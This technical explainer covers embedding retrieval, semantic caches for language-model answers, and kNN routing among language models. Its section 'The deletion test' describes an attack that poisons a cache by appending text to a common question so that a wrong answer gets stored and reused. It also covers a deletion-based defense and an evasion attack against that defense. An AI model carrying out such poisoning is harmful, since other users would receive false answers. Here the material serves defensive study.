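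Recall therefore measures how well the index reproduces the encoder's ranking, whether or not that ranking is good. When a system returns the wrong match, the developer can rerun the query with an exact search. If the exact search finds the right prompt, a larger ef may fix the problem. If it returns the same wrong prompt, only a different encoder or an additional check will help.

### Top k or a threshold

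Taking the top k items works when a language model or a person will read the results and ignore the bad ones. A system that returns a stored answer directly also needs a similarity threshold.

A system can combine the two rules by checking several neighbours above a threshold. Xin and Abouelseoud looked at requests whose nearest neighbour was wrong and had a cosine between 0.80 and 0.97. One of the next four neighbours was correct and above 0.80 for 12% of these chat prompts and 19% of these web searches. When a second model checked the two nearest neighbours instead of only the first, the share of chat requests answered from the store rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, with no significant increase in errors. For web searches, the share rose by 1.2 points, but errors rose significantly at about half of the settings.

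The threshold can also depend on the request. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues, 2025) proposes a higher threshold for requests for computer code, where small details matter, and a lower one when calling the model would be slow or expensive. The higher threshold for code makes sense, but a stored answer is no more likely to be right because calling the model would be slow or expensive.

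Their system can also combine several stored answers if the sum of their similarities to the new prompt is high enough. This could answer a two-part question using the answers to two earlier questions. But the sum could also be high enough when both stored answers address the first part, leaving the second part unanswered.

### How vector length limits the possible results

When a search should return several items, the number of dimensions also limits which groups can rank first. Suppose an encoder turns each message into two numbers and places four messages around a circle in the order A, B, C, D. The two vectors nearest to any query on the circle are always next to each other, so A and C can't be the top two. At most four of the six possible pairs can rank first, however good the encoder is.

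Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Take n stored vectors of length 1 with d numbers each. Suppose that for every group of k items there is a query that ranks exactly that group first, and that the group's lowest score is at least 2γ above the highest score outside it. Then, writing C(n, k) for the number of possible groups:

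C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof relies on a limit to how many queries fit in the space. Two queries that need different groups must rank some pair of items in opposite orders, each with a gap of at least 2γ. This requires the queries to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so the number of queries is at most the ratio of the volumes, ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ.

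There are 4,950 possible pairs of 100 items. If the required gap is 0.2, γ is 0.1 and the bound is log 4,950 / log 11, or about 3.5, so each vector must have at least four numbers. With the same gap, covering every group of 1,000 items from a million requires at least 3,296 numbers per vector, far more than the 768 in EmbeddingGemma 2's vectors.

This result depends on the required gap. An appendix covers the case with no required gap, using a measure called sign rank. In that case, about 2k dimensions are enough for any number of items, although the construction needs unlimited numerical precision.

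The bound hardly matters for a system that reuses one stored answer. With k = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the bound requires only six dimensions for a million prompts. Such a system's wrong answers come from where the encoder places the prompts, not from too few dimensions.

### The LIMIT dataset and a reply

To test real encoders, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short documents and 1,000 queries. Each document lists things one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing. Exactly two documents are correct for each query. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs within it. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

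The table shows recall, here the percentage of correct documents that each method found.

| Method | Top 100 of 50,000 documents | Top 2 of 46 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 93.6 | 97.8 |

BM25 did well because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms in the smaller version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embedding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generative model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents in one prompt.

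The theorem doesn't explain these low scores. Weller and colleagues also adjusted vectors directly, without any text, and found that 12 numbers per vector were enough to represent every pair among 46 documents, whereas the encoders failed with up to 4,096.

A later study, *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), suggests that poor retrieval comes from how the query is encoded. The study kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best possible vector for each query. Across 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors nearly always gave a recall above 95%, while real encoders rarely exceeded 50%.

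Training on similar queries didn't close the gap. Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned LIMIT's training queries perfectly but scored only 6.8% on new ones, even though the training had covered all 46 correct documents. GTE-ModernColBERT scored 99.8% after training. It compares individual query tokens with individual document tokens, which suits a task that depends on matching one phrase. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) examines whether a single vector with as many numbers as all the token vectors combined could do equally well, which earlier comparisons had left open.

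Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist and still be impractical to learn. In their artificial task, a small network could find every correct document. But any training method that uses only averages over the examples, as common methods approximately do, would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Changing one word of a query in this task can completely change which documents are correct, so the correct documents for similar queries give little guidance. The proof doesn't show that real search tasks are this hard.

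### Semantic caches

A semantic cache is a store that answers a new query with the saved answer to an earlier, similar one. It handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the prompt into a vector.
2. The index finds the nearest stored vector.
3. If the similarity passes the threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. This is a hit.
4. Otherwise, the language model writes a new answer, and the cache stores it with the prompt and its vector. This is a miss.

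A false hit is a hit whose stored answer is wrong for the new prompt. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of requests, and the error rate is the number of false hits divided by the number of requests. The error rate can be low just because the cache has few hits, so it also helps to know what share of the hits are false.

Xin and Abouelseoud tested fixed thresholds on two public benchmarks, LmArena (60,000 chat prompts) and SearchQueries (150,000 web searches). At a threshold of 0.80, the cache returned a wrong answer to 11.4% of the chat prompts and 34.3% of the searches, according to the benchmarks' labels. The table applies these error rates to 10,000 queries.

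| Benchmark and threshold | Hits | False hits | Share of hits that are false | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.80 | 9,970 | 1,140 | 11% | 30 |
| Chat, 0.97 | 7,280 | 516 | 7% | 2,720 |
| Chat, 0.99 | 3,610 | 268 | 7% | 6,390 |
| Search, 0.80 | 8,560 | 3,430 | 40% | 1,440 |
| Search, 0.97 | 2,810 | 466 | 17% | 7,190 |
| Search, 0.99 | 1,090 | 137 | 13% | 8,910 |

For web searches, lowering the threshold from 0.97 to 0.80 avoids 5,750 model calls but adds 2,964 false hits, or about one for every two calls avoided. The hit rates are also higher than many services could expect, especially for chat, where the benchmark contains up to 23 paraphrases of each prompt. Among customer messages to Amazon on Twitter, only 1% to 1.5% of matches with a cosine similarity between 0.80 and 0.97 had received essentially the same reply.

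### Checking a match before using it

A verifier is a second model that checks whether a stored answer fits the new prompt. Xin and Abouelseoud used one only for uncertain matches. Their cache reused the stored answer when the cosine similarity was at least 0.97, sent matches between a lower limit and 0.97 to the verifier, and called the language model for matches below that limit.

At the same error rate, a perfect verifier, simulated with the benchmark labels, had a hit rate up to 20.6 percentage points higher than a fixed threshold for chat and up to 27.9 points higher for search.

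The real verifier was a small cross-encoder trained on the search dataset MS MARCO. Models trained on that dataset also did badly at detecting swapped words. The verifier raised the hit rate for chat by 0.9 to 3.1 points, but for search it was worse than a fixed threshold at five of six settings and tied at the other. Neither a version with twice as many layers nor a larger model with different training was clearly better.

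Training the same cross-encoder on labelled matches from each benchmark helped more. The trained model beat the fixed threshold at all 18 settings across the two benchmarks and a set of Quora questions. Its largest gains were 6.9 points for chat, 2.3 for search and 0.9 for Quora. Training still worked when up to about 30% of the labels were wrong. But it made the cross-encoder worse on Comcast's support messages, where the share of uncertain matches that were reusable rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% later.

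Two alternatives that use less compute didn't work. Requiring both prompts to have the same main verb can't separate "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". When a language model edited the rejected answers to fit the new prompt, another check marked 22% to 61% of the edited answers wrong, though some of those were probably acceptable.

A verifier also takes time. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes Krites, a system in which a language model judges matches in the background, so only later requests benefit. According to the paper, making users wait for the judge would remove much of the benefit of caching. A small cross-encoder adds only a short wait. Xin and Abouelseoud measured about 33 milliseconds per check, or 9 to 19 milliseconds averaged over all requests. A language model can take much longer, and one used as a judge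 in a separate study took 4.4 seconds per hit.

### Noise in the labels

In the benchmarks, a hit counts as correct only if the two questions belong to the same group, so a hit can count as false even when the stored answer would have been fine. For example, "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card" are in different groups.

Xin and Abouelseoud had a person check a sample without seeing the labels. They estimate that 82% of the chat hits above 0.97 labelled false were reusable, as were 88% of those for search. At that rate, about 56 of the 466 false search hits in the table would be truly false. Most of the remaining chat "errors" were probably labelling mistakes, which may explain why raising the chat threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 didn't lower the share of false hits.

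Labels were more reliable between 0.80 and 0.97, but still noisy. For search, the checker accepted 40% of the matches labelled wrong and rejected 12% of those labelled correct. Applying these rates would lower the error rate at the 0.80 threshold from 34% to about 22%. This is a rough estimate because one person checked only 25 matches of each kind.

When Xin and Abouelseoud corrected the labels above 0.97, comparisons between methods at the same error rate hardly changed, but the absolute error rates did. A developer who needs to know how many users receive wrong answers should therefore have people check the answers.

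### Learning a rule for each stored prompt

A single threshold treats all stored prompts alike, although some have many close neighbours that need different answers. vCache (Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate rule for each entry. The operator chooses an error limit δ, such as 1%. When the cache calls the model for a new prompt, it records the prompt's similarity to the nearest stored entry and whether that entry's answer would have been right. From each entry's records, it fits a curve that estimates the probability that the stored answer is right at a given similarity.

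vCache uses a cautious estimate from this curve, α, and calls the model with probability:

1 − δ / (1 − α)

If the result is negative, the cache always uses the stored answer. Suppose δ is 1% and α is 0.97, so the estimated risk of a wrong answer is 3%. The cache calls the model with probability 1 − 0.01/0.03, or two thirds, and otherwise uses the stored answer. The chance of a false hit is then one third of 3%, or 1%, which equals δ.

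This caution keeps the hit rate low. An entry needs four recorded comparisons before it can produce a hit, and many entries never reach four. With δ at 1%, Xin and Abouelseoud measured hit rates of 1.2% for chat and 0.8% for search.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured 16.4% and 3.5% on the same two benchmarks. One possible reason for the difference is that Xin and Abouelseoud stored every prompt, whereas vCache normally stores a prompt only after a miss, according to *MVR-cache* (2026). Storing every paraphrase spreads the comparisons over more entries, so fewer entries reach four comparisons.

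vCache's guarantee assumes that the curve has the right shape and that queries arrive independently from an unchanging mix. It also depends on what counts as correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a vCache-style cache that treated an answer as correct if it matched the model's own answer. Between 62% and 92% of its hits were wrong when compared with the true answers, because the model itself was often wrong. A limit on disagreement with the model isn't a limit on factual errors.

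### Error budgets when traffic changes

An operator may care more about the total number of wrong answers than about the risk of a wrong answer on each request. Cui and colleagues treat δ as an error budget shared by all queries. In their tests on three benchmarks, vCache used 12% to 55% of that budget.

A made-up example shows why. With 10,000 queries and an error limit of 1%, the cache can return at most 100 wrong answers. Suppose 4,000 of the queries have a possible match, and these fall into three groups, each with a known risk of a wrong answer. The last column shows a cache that accepts the safest matches first until it reaches the limit.

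| Queries | Risk that the match is wrong | Hits with a 1% limit on each query | Hits with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 333 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 600 |
| Total expected errors | | 30 | 100 |

The shared budget raises the number of hits from 2,433 to 3,600. But some users now face a 10% chance of a wrong answer, which the limit on each query would have prevented. A shared budget is suitable only when the errors are about equally harmful, so a home assistant shouldn't offset the risk of door commands with safe questions about the weather.

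Cui and colleagues' system, Surplus, has to estimate the risks. It combines evidence from stored prompts that appear to be paraphrases, sorts possible hits into 48 risk groups, and accepts groups in order of risk while the estimated error stays within the budget. Each model call supplies a new label for one of the groups, so the estimates can adjust as traffic changes.

Surplus also checks itself by sending a random share φ of its would-be hits to the model instead. If A of these audited hits would have been wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers it has given users is:

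A × (1 − φ) / φ

With 5% audited and four errors found, the estimated number of errors in the unaudited 95% is 4 × 0.95/0.05, or 76. When estimated errors exceed the budget, Surplus accepts fewer matches.

Cui and colleagues prove that the audit estimate is right on average for any order of queries, as long as the audits are random and the labels are correct. This doesn't guarantee that the cache stays within its error limit, because a single estimate can be too low. In the experiments, Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of query stream and limit, and vCache in 14. Surplus's highest error rate was 84% of the limit.

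Another method set a threshold using the first 10% of queries and kept it fixed. Its guarantee depends on later queries resembling those early ones. On a stream sorted by topic, its error rate reached 18 times the limit.

With a 1% limit, Surplus raised the hit rate from vCache's 16.4% to 25.5% on the chat benchmark, and from 3.5% to 6.9% on the search benchmark. On the stream sorted by topic, however, vCache had more hits at limits of 1% and 2%. Human reviewers were stricter about search hits than the benchmark labels were. Xin and Abouelseoud found labels that were too strict, but they estimated this for high-similarity hits already labelled wrong, so both findings can be true.

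### The deletion test

The error estimates above cover accidental errors, but an attacker can also plant false answers in the cache. The attacker sends a prompt that contains a common question plus text that makes the model answer it wrongly. If the vector for the whole prompt is close to the vector for the question alone, the cache will later give the wrong answer to other users who ask that question.

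Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, propose deleting parts of the stored prompt to see whether the rest becomes more similar to the new one. For a new prompt q and a stored prompt k, with E(·) for the vector and s for any shortened version of k:

deletion gain = (largest cos(E(s), E(q)) for any s) − cos(E(k), E(q))

Suppose a user asks "when does the pharmacy close?" and the nearest stored prompt is "what time does the pharmacy close, given that it now shuts at noon". The cosine similarity between the two might be 0.90. Deleting the added clause from the stored prompt might raise it to 0.97, a deletion gain of 0.07. Deleting words from a true paraphrase usually lowers the similarity, so the gain is negative.

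Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" can also produce a positive gain, so a second check tests whether the deleted text affected the stored answer. It flags the match if the deleted words appear in the answer but not in the new prompt, or if deleting them makes the stored prompt much less similar to its answer. In this example, "noon" would probably meet the first condition. The cache rejects a match only if both checks flag it.

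The method blocked 82% to 98% of the planted entries in three kinds of attack, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of valid hits. It added about 0.02 milliseconds per hit, because the cache encodes the shortened versions when it stores the prompt. An attack designed to evade the method succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without a defence.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the deletion gain is positive if one of the shortened versions is close enough to the original question, but the search may not find such a version. The method also assumes that the model answers ordinary versions of the question correctly and that the stored prompt contains everything the attacker sent. An attack spread over several conversation turns could violate the second assumption. The test is also unlikely to catch a reversal. If the stored prompt is "unlock the front door" and the new one is "lock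 the front door", deleting "unlock" leaves "the front door", which is probably less similar to the new prompt than the full stored prompt is.

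## Predicting from a query's neighbours

A semantic cache gives the user one neighbour's answer, so a single bad match does harm. kNN prediction is less sensitive to bad matches. The system records the outcomes of earlier prompts, finds the prompts nearest to a new one and averages their outcomes. The neighbours can make different requests, as long as their outcomes are similar. For example, it is dangerous for a cache to match "lock the front door" with "unlock the front door", but a small language model that can handle one of these commands can probably handle the other.

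Prediction from neighbours is mainly used in routers, which predict which of several language models should answer a query. The same method can predict other labels, such as a prompt's topic or whether the user will complain about the answer. It averages the neighbours' labels if they are numbers and takes a majority vote if they are categories.

### Score minus cost

A router usually has to weigh quality against price. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, and Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, use the same rule. For each candidate model, they average the recorded scores r and costs c over the k nearest stored prompts. The router then chooses the model with the highest predicted utility:

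predicted utility = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k − λ × (c₁ + … + c_k) / k

The cost penalty λ determines how much money a gain in quality is worth. If a correct answer scores 1 and costs are in dollars, a correct answer is worth 1/λ dollars.

Suppose a user asks "How many days are there between 3 March and 9 June?" The table lists the five nearest stored prompts, with made-up results for a small model and a large one.

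| Stored prompt | Small model: score, cost | Large model: score, cost |
|---|---|---|
| "How many days are in March and April together?" | 1, $0.001 | 1, $0.01 |
| "How many working days are there between 3 May and 20 June?" | 0, $0.002 | 1, $0.03 |
| "How many days are there from 1 June to 1 July?" | 1, $0.001 | 1, $0.01 |
| "What date is 90 days after 5 January?" | 1, $0.001 | 0, $0.02 |
| "How many Mondays fall between 2 April and 9 August?" | 0, $0.002 | 1, $0.03 |
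| Average | 0.6, $0.0014 | 0.8, $0.02 |

If λ is 5, a correct answer is worth $0.20, and the predicted utilities are:

small model: 0.6 − 5 × 0.0014 = 0.593

large model: 0.8 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.700

The router chooses the large model. If λ is 20, a correct answer is worth $0.05, and the router chooses the small model because its utility is 0.572 and the large model's is 0.400. The large model gives 0.2 more correct answers per prompt for an extra $0.0186, or about $0.09 per extra correct answer, so the router switches models when a correct answer is worth about that much.

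Li also describes a version in which each neighbour votes for the model that did best on it. With λ at 5, the small model wins this vote by three to two, although the averages favour the large one. Two of the small model's votes come from prompts that both models answered correctly, where it was only slightly cheaper. The results differ because voting, unlike averaging, ignores how much better one model did on each prompt.

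The records are expensive to collect, because the developer must run every candidate model on every stored prompt and grade the answers. Doing this for 13 leading models and 12,446 prompts cost about $2,770 in *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Simple and complex routers

Li compared kNN with linear models, small neural networks, graph networks and attention-based routers on ten pools of models, using the same BERT vectors throughout. Each score summarises the quality a router achieves across a range of budgets, with 100 as the maximum. The oracle is a hypothetical router that is given every result in advance and always makes the best choice.

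| Router | Average score |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 64.91 |
| Linear model | 53.14 |
| kNN, k = 100 | 52.68 |
| Graph network, k = 100 | 51.82 |
| Small neural network | 51.71 |
| Attention over neighbours, k = 100 | 50.18 |
| kNN, k = 10 | 49.23 |
| Random choice | 40.35 |

kNN with 100 neighbours covers half the distance between random choice and the oracle. Li's subtitle says that simple kNN beats complex learned routers, and in these averages it usually does, but the linear model is slightly better still. On tests with images and text, kNN came first with 72.12, against 71.68 for the linear model. It was also fast. Routing every RouterBench prompt took about 66 seconds with kNN and more than 860 with the graph and attention methods.

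The number of neighbours greatly affects kNN's score. In one pool of Qwen 2.5 models, kNN scored 39.67 with ten neighbours and 56.18 with 100, while random choice scored 41.98.

### Locality

Li explains these results by locality, the property that a model performs similarly on nearby prompts. For any two prompts x₁ and x₂ and any model m:

if d(x₁, x₂) < δ, then |u(x₁, m) − u(x₂, m)| < ε(δ)

Here d is the distance between the vectors, u is the model's utility, and ε(δ) is a tolerance that grows with δ and is 0 when δ is 0.

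This condition is more plausible for a model's chance of success than for its individual answers. If a model answers one prompt correctly and a near-duplicate wrongly, the scores differ by 1 even though the distance is almost zero, so the condition, taken literally, fails.

To test locality, Li measured how strongly all the models' scores on one prompt correlated with their scores on another, then binned the prompt pairs by distance. Agreement between scores fell as distance grew, and the correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and −0.875 on a set of school mathematics problems.

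These correlations are between bin averages, which hide the variation among individual pairs. Suppose five equal bins, evenly spaced by distance, have average agreements of 0.34, 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26. The correlation across the bins is −1, but if agreement within each bin has a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlation across individual pairs is only about −0.07. Li's figures therefore support averaging over many neighbours, but they don't show that the two queries in each close pair behave alike.

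Among prompts with the same source and topic, a prompt's nearest neighbours can be only slightly closer to it in difficulty than random prompts are. Torti and colleagues tested this, measuring difficulty by the share of candidate models that solved a prompt. On RouterBench, a prompt's difficulty differed from that of its ten nearest neighbours by 0.246 on average, and from that of random prompts by 0.257, so the neighbours were only 4% closer. On SPROUT, another routing benchmark, they were 25% closer, although unlabelled subtopics may account for part of this.

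### Intrinsic dimension

Li also derives how many stored prompts kNN needs. The answer depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the vectors really vary around a typical point. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if each vector contains 768 numbers. For a radius δ and an intrinsic dimension d, the number of prompts grows in proportion to:

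(1/δ)ᵈ

Predicting for a new prompt requires stored prompts within the radius, so balls of that radius around the stored prompts have to cover the whole space. Halving the radius doubles the number of balls needed to cover a line and quadruples the number needed to cover a surface.

Li estimates intrinsic dimensions of about 2 to 28 for the RouterBench vectors and 13 to 18 for the image-and-text vectors. These are low compared with the thousands of numbers a vector can contain, but the bound still changes greatly within that range.

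| Intrinsic dimension | Halving the radius multiplies the prompts needed by | Doubling the prompts shrinks the radius by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 29% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 5.2% |
| 28 | about 270 million | 2.4% |

At dimension 28, no realistic amount of extra data would bring the neighbours much closer.

Li's bound for a trained network with L layers is at least proportional to L/ε(δ)². If utility changes in proportion to distance, halving the error quadruples this bound in any dimension. A real network may need more data than the bound requires, but above dimension 2 the theorem gives no clear reason to prefer kNN. Benchmark prompts form dense groups of similar questions, and kNN probably does well because a few examples from the right group can show which model is good at those questions.

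### The routing plateau

Larger comparisons in 2026 found that most routers perform about equally well. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks with six encoders. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and kNN was in the leading group on every benchmark. The best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

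Hard prompts, which only a few of the candidate models answer correctly, made up 9% to 43% of the prompts but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. The routers mostly chose the models that were strongest overall, and did so about as often on hard prompts as on the rest. But the models that could answer the hard prompts were spread much more evenly across the pool.

Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 prompts to 302,000, used a larger encoder and fine-tuned it for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, to 69.38%. kNN reached the same accuracy with the extra data and the larger encoder, without fine-tuning.

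Li and colleagues found a similar plateau with different models and datasets. The leading routers they tested did about as well as a lookup table that assigns one model to each dataset, and replacing the encoder made little difference. When at most three of 20 models could answer a question, two leading routers chose one of those models less than a quarter of the time.

In a small experiment, Lee (2026, *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*) ran 14 models twice on 294 questions of seven types. Routing could improve on the best single model for 29 of the questions, and a fixed lookup table with one model per question type recovered 21 of them. Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

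Small gains may also be noise. In Lee's repeated runs, 5.37% of the individual scores changed even though nothing else had. One leading model answered 249 questions correctly in the first run and 252 in the second, a difference of 1 percentage point. Larger benchmarks average out more of this noise, but a lead of 0.2 points over another router means little without repeated runs.

Commercial routers also seem to rely on a prompt's source. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings. It compared each with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, weighted so that the total cost was the same. None was more accurate than the random choice, and some were more than 10 points worse. Most sent nearly all the prompts from a given source to a single model, whether the prompts were easy or hard. A random choice between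 these two models is difficult to beat, because Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus at 4% of the cost.

Wang and colleagues argue that the score-minus-cost rule itself rewards such behaviour. A stronger model helps most on moderately hard prompts, since both models tend to fail on the hardest ones. It also costs least when the answer is short, so the rule tends to select it for short answers, even though prompts with longer answers tend to be harder. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. When both models will fail, the rule selects the cheaper one. Wang and colleagues think users would still want the stronger model to try, but they present this as a judgement that readers may reject.

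### Unfamiliar tasks

If a router mainly recognises the source of a prompt, it should perform poorly on prompts from sources absent from its training data. Torti and colleagues tested this on RouterBench, which combines 34,771 prompts from seven older benchmarks, and on SPROUT, which combines 43,887 prompts from six. Their semantic encoder was GTE-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which was trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

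On familiar tasks, 95.5% of a RouterBench prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from the same source benchmark, compared with 29.6% for randomly chosen prompts. On SPROUT the figure was 97.3%. Knowing a prompt's neighbours was therefore almost the same as knowing its source, which explains why kNN performed about as well as a lookup table.

Torti and colleagues then removed each source in turn from the stored prompts and used its prompts as the test. Most of the neighbours now came from a single other source, which supplied an average of 78.4% of them for RouterBench and 84.1% for SPROUT. This source often predicted the differences between models poorly. When they ranked the six remaining RouterBench sources by how many neighbours each supplied, the source that best predicted these differences had an average rank of 3.24, close to the 3.5 expected by chance.

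The next table shows the resulting utility, averaged over 13 cost penalties from 0 to 500. At the highest penalty, a correct answer is worth a fifth of a cent.

| Method on unfamiliar sources | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| kNN, semantic vectors | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| kNN, semantic vectors, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| kNN, hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
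| Family Adaptation, semantic vectors | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Family Adaptation, hidden states | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

With semantic vectors, kNN did no better than always using the best single model. In an earlier test, Li trained routers on one RouterBench dataset and tested them on others. kNN's score fell by 2.63 points, less than that of any other method, and Li concluded that kNN is more robust to new tasks. Both findings can be true, because Li compared the routers with one another rather than with a fixed choice of model.

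Torti and colleagues got better results by replacing the vectors. They ran each prompt through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generative model, as far as layer 21 and used the hidden state of the last token. With the same kNN rule, utility rose from 0.6615 to 0.7007 on RouterBench and also rose on SPROUT. Six of the seven routing rules they tried improved on both benchmarks, while the seventh, a clustering method, improved only on SPROUT.

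### How the neighbourhoods changed

Switching from semantic vectors to hidden states didn't make the neighbourhoods more varied, but it often changed which source supplied most of the neighbours. One source still supplied 72.7% of them on RouterBench and 92.0% on SPROUT. Torti and colleagues found the clearest change in answer format (multiple-choice or free-form). The share of neighbours with the same format as the new prompt rose from 76.4% with semantic vectors to 99.9% with hidden states on RouterBench, and from 58.9% to 90.2% on SPROUT.

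A semantic encoder might place a multiple-choice chemistry question next to a request to explain a reaction, because both are about chemistry, even though they need different answer formats. The hidden state comes from a model that is about to answer, so it presumably reflects what kind of answer the prompt needs. Format rarely changes within a single source, so semantic neighbours from the same source have the right format, and the mismatch only appears when the task is new.

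As a check, Torti and colleagues kept the semantic vectors but allowed only neighbours with the same answer format. This recovered 92% of the gain from hidden states on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT. The 92% isn't purely an effect of format, because the restriction also removes whole sources from the search.

Using the hidden states only to predict cost gave most of the improvement on RouterBench (0.6965), while using them only to predict scores gave most of it on SPROUT (0.7709). The RouterBench result makes sense if format mainly affects an answer's length, and therefore its cost, because a multiple-choice answer can be one letter and a free-form answer several paragraphs. Format explains much less on SPROUT, and Torti and colleagues leave open which other properties the hidden states capture there.

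Part of the failure came from the kNN rule, which missed useful information in the semantic vectors. In Torti and colleagues' Family Adaptation method, a linear classifier estimates how much a new prompt resembles each known source. The router then averages the results of whole sources, weighted by those estimates. With the original semantic vectors, this method scored 0.7006 on RouterBench, almost the same as kNN with hidden states.

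When cost didn't matter, no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar sources, so the routers' gains came from saving money without losing much accuracy. Torti and colleagues compared only one main pair of encoders. They also chose layer 21 after exploring the RouterBench data, so the smaller gain on SPROUT is more independent evidence.

### Routing without an encoder

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the plateau study, tested whether a router needs vectors from a neural network. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, they replaced the vectors with 128 regular expressions, which are text patterns that a program can search for, such as "any digit" or "a word that starts with a capital letter". Most of the 128 features count matches.

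To find useful patterns, Lu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, into thousands of simpler features. They sorted these features into 128 groups. Claude Opus 5 then wrote patterns to imitate each group and tried again after seeing how well they matched. Its instructions ruled out patterns based on topic words. The final set includes patterns for capitals, punctuation, accented letters, numbers, line lengths, mathematical symbols and code.

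The router feeds the 128 values into a large set of decision trees, which predict each model's score. Its accuracy averaged 76.43% across four benchmarks, against 76.41% for the best neural vectors, hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B. Always using the best single model gave 73.50%. The router typically took 2.2 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, while a router with a small Qwen encoder took 19.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

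Counts of words, capitals, digits and punctuation marks would be useless for matching queries in a cache. The queries "lock the front door" and "play the next song" both have four words and no capitals, digits or punctuation, so a cache that compared only these features could not distinguish them. But a router could reasonably send both to the same small model.

To test whether a method that depends on surface patterns is fragile, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test prompts in four ways.

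| Features | Original | Misspelled | Synonyms | Restructured | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 regular expressions | 76.43 | 76.43 | 75.74 | 75.41 | 74.92 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B hidden states | 76.33 | 75.80 | 75.28 | 75.71 | 75.18 |
| TF-IDF | 75.70 | 75.27 | 74.43 | 75.06 | 74.27 |
| MPNet (semantic encoder) | 74.96 | 74.81 | 74.69 | 74.92 | 74.63 |

Misspellings didn't lower the average accuracy of the regular expressions. "Lock the fornt door" has the same number of words, word lengths and capitals as the correct version, but an encoder receives different tokens. Paraphrasing cut the regular expressions' advantage over the best single model from 2.93 points to 1.42, and the Qwen hidden states were then more accurate. MPNet's advantage fell much less, but it was smaller to begin with.

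The test reused the candidate models' scores on the original prompts for the rewritten ones. It therefore shows whether the router still chooses well when the wording changes, but not whether a misspelling makes the models' answers worse.

With kNN, the regular expressions had an accuracy of only 75.01%, lower than that of any neural encoder in the comparison. Digit counts and long-word counts differ in scale and importance, which a plain distance doesn't account for, whereas decision trees learn a separate cutoff for each feature. The result is therefore evidence that surface features are enough for routing, but not that distances between them are meaningful.

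It also does not show that the router would work on a new task. Lu and colleagues removed the fixed instructions that identify each source, such as a standard heading above every multiple-choice question, but the features still grouped prompts by source. When two prompts reached many of the same end points in the decision trees, they came from the same source 68% of the time, compared with 18% for random pairs. The training and test prompts in the main tests also came from the same benchmarks.

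### What semantic vectors suppress

A prompt's raw text contains clues about the kind of answer required. A list of lettered options suggests a one-letter reply, indentation and brackets suggest code, and a long passage before a question suggests a reading task. Contrastive training leads a semantic encoder to ignore many of these clues. That helps a cache match paraphrases, but it can remove information needed for routing.

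The accuracy figures from Lu and colleagues fit this explanation. All five semantic encoders they compared scored between 74.92% and 75.09%, below even TF-IDF at 75.70%, while the hidden states of generative models scored above 76.3%. The size of the encoder hardly mattered, as Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters all scored between 76.31% and 76.52%.

Semantic vectors suppress differences in answer format rather than erase them, since Family Adaptation got good results from such vectors on RouterBench. A small classifier can find a difference in format that has little effect on cosine similarity, just as other classifiers found differences in meaning that cosine similarity missed. An easy first fix for a developer who already has semantic vectors is to sort the stored prompts by answer format and search only those that match the query's format.

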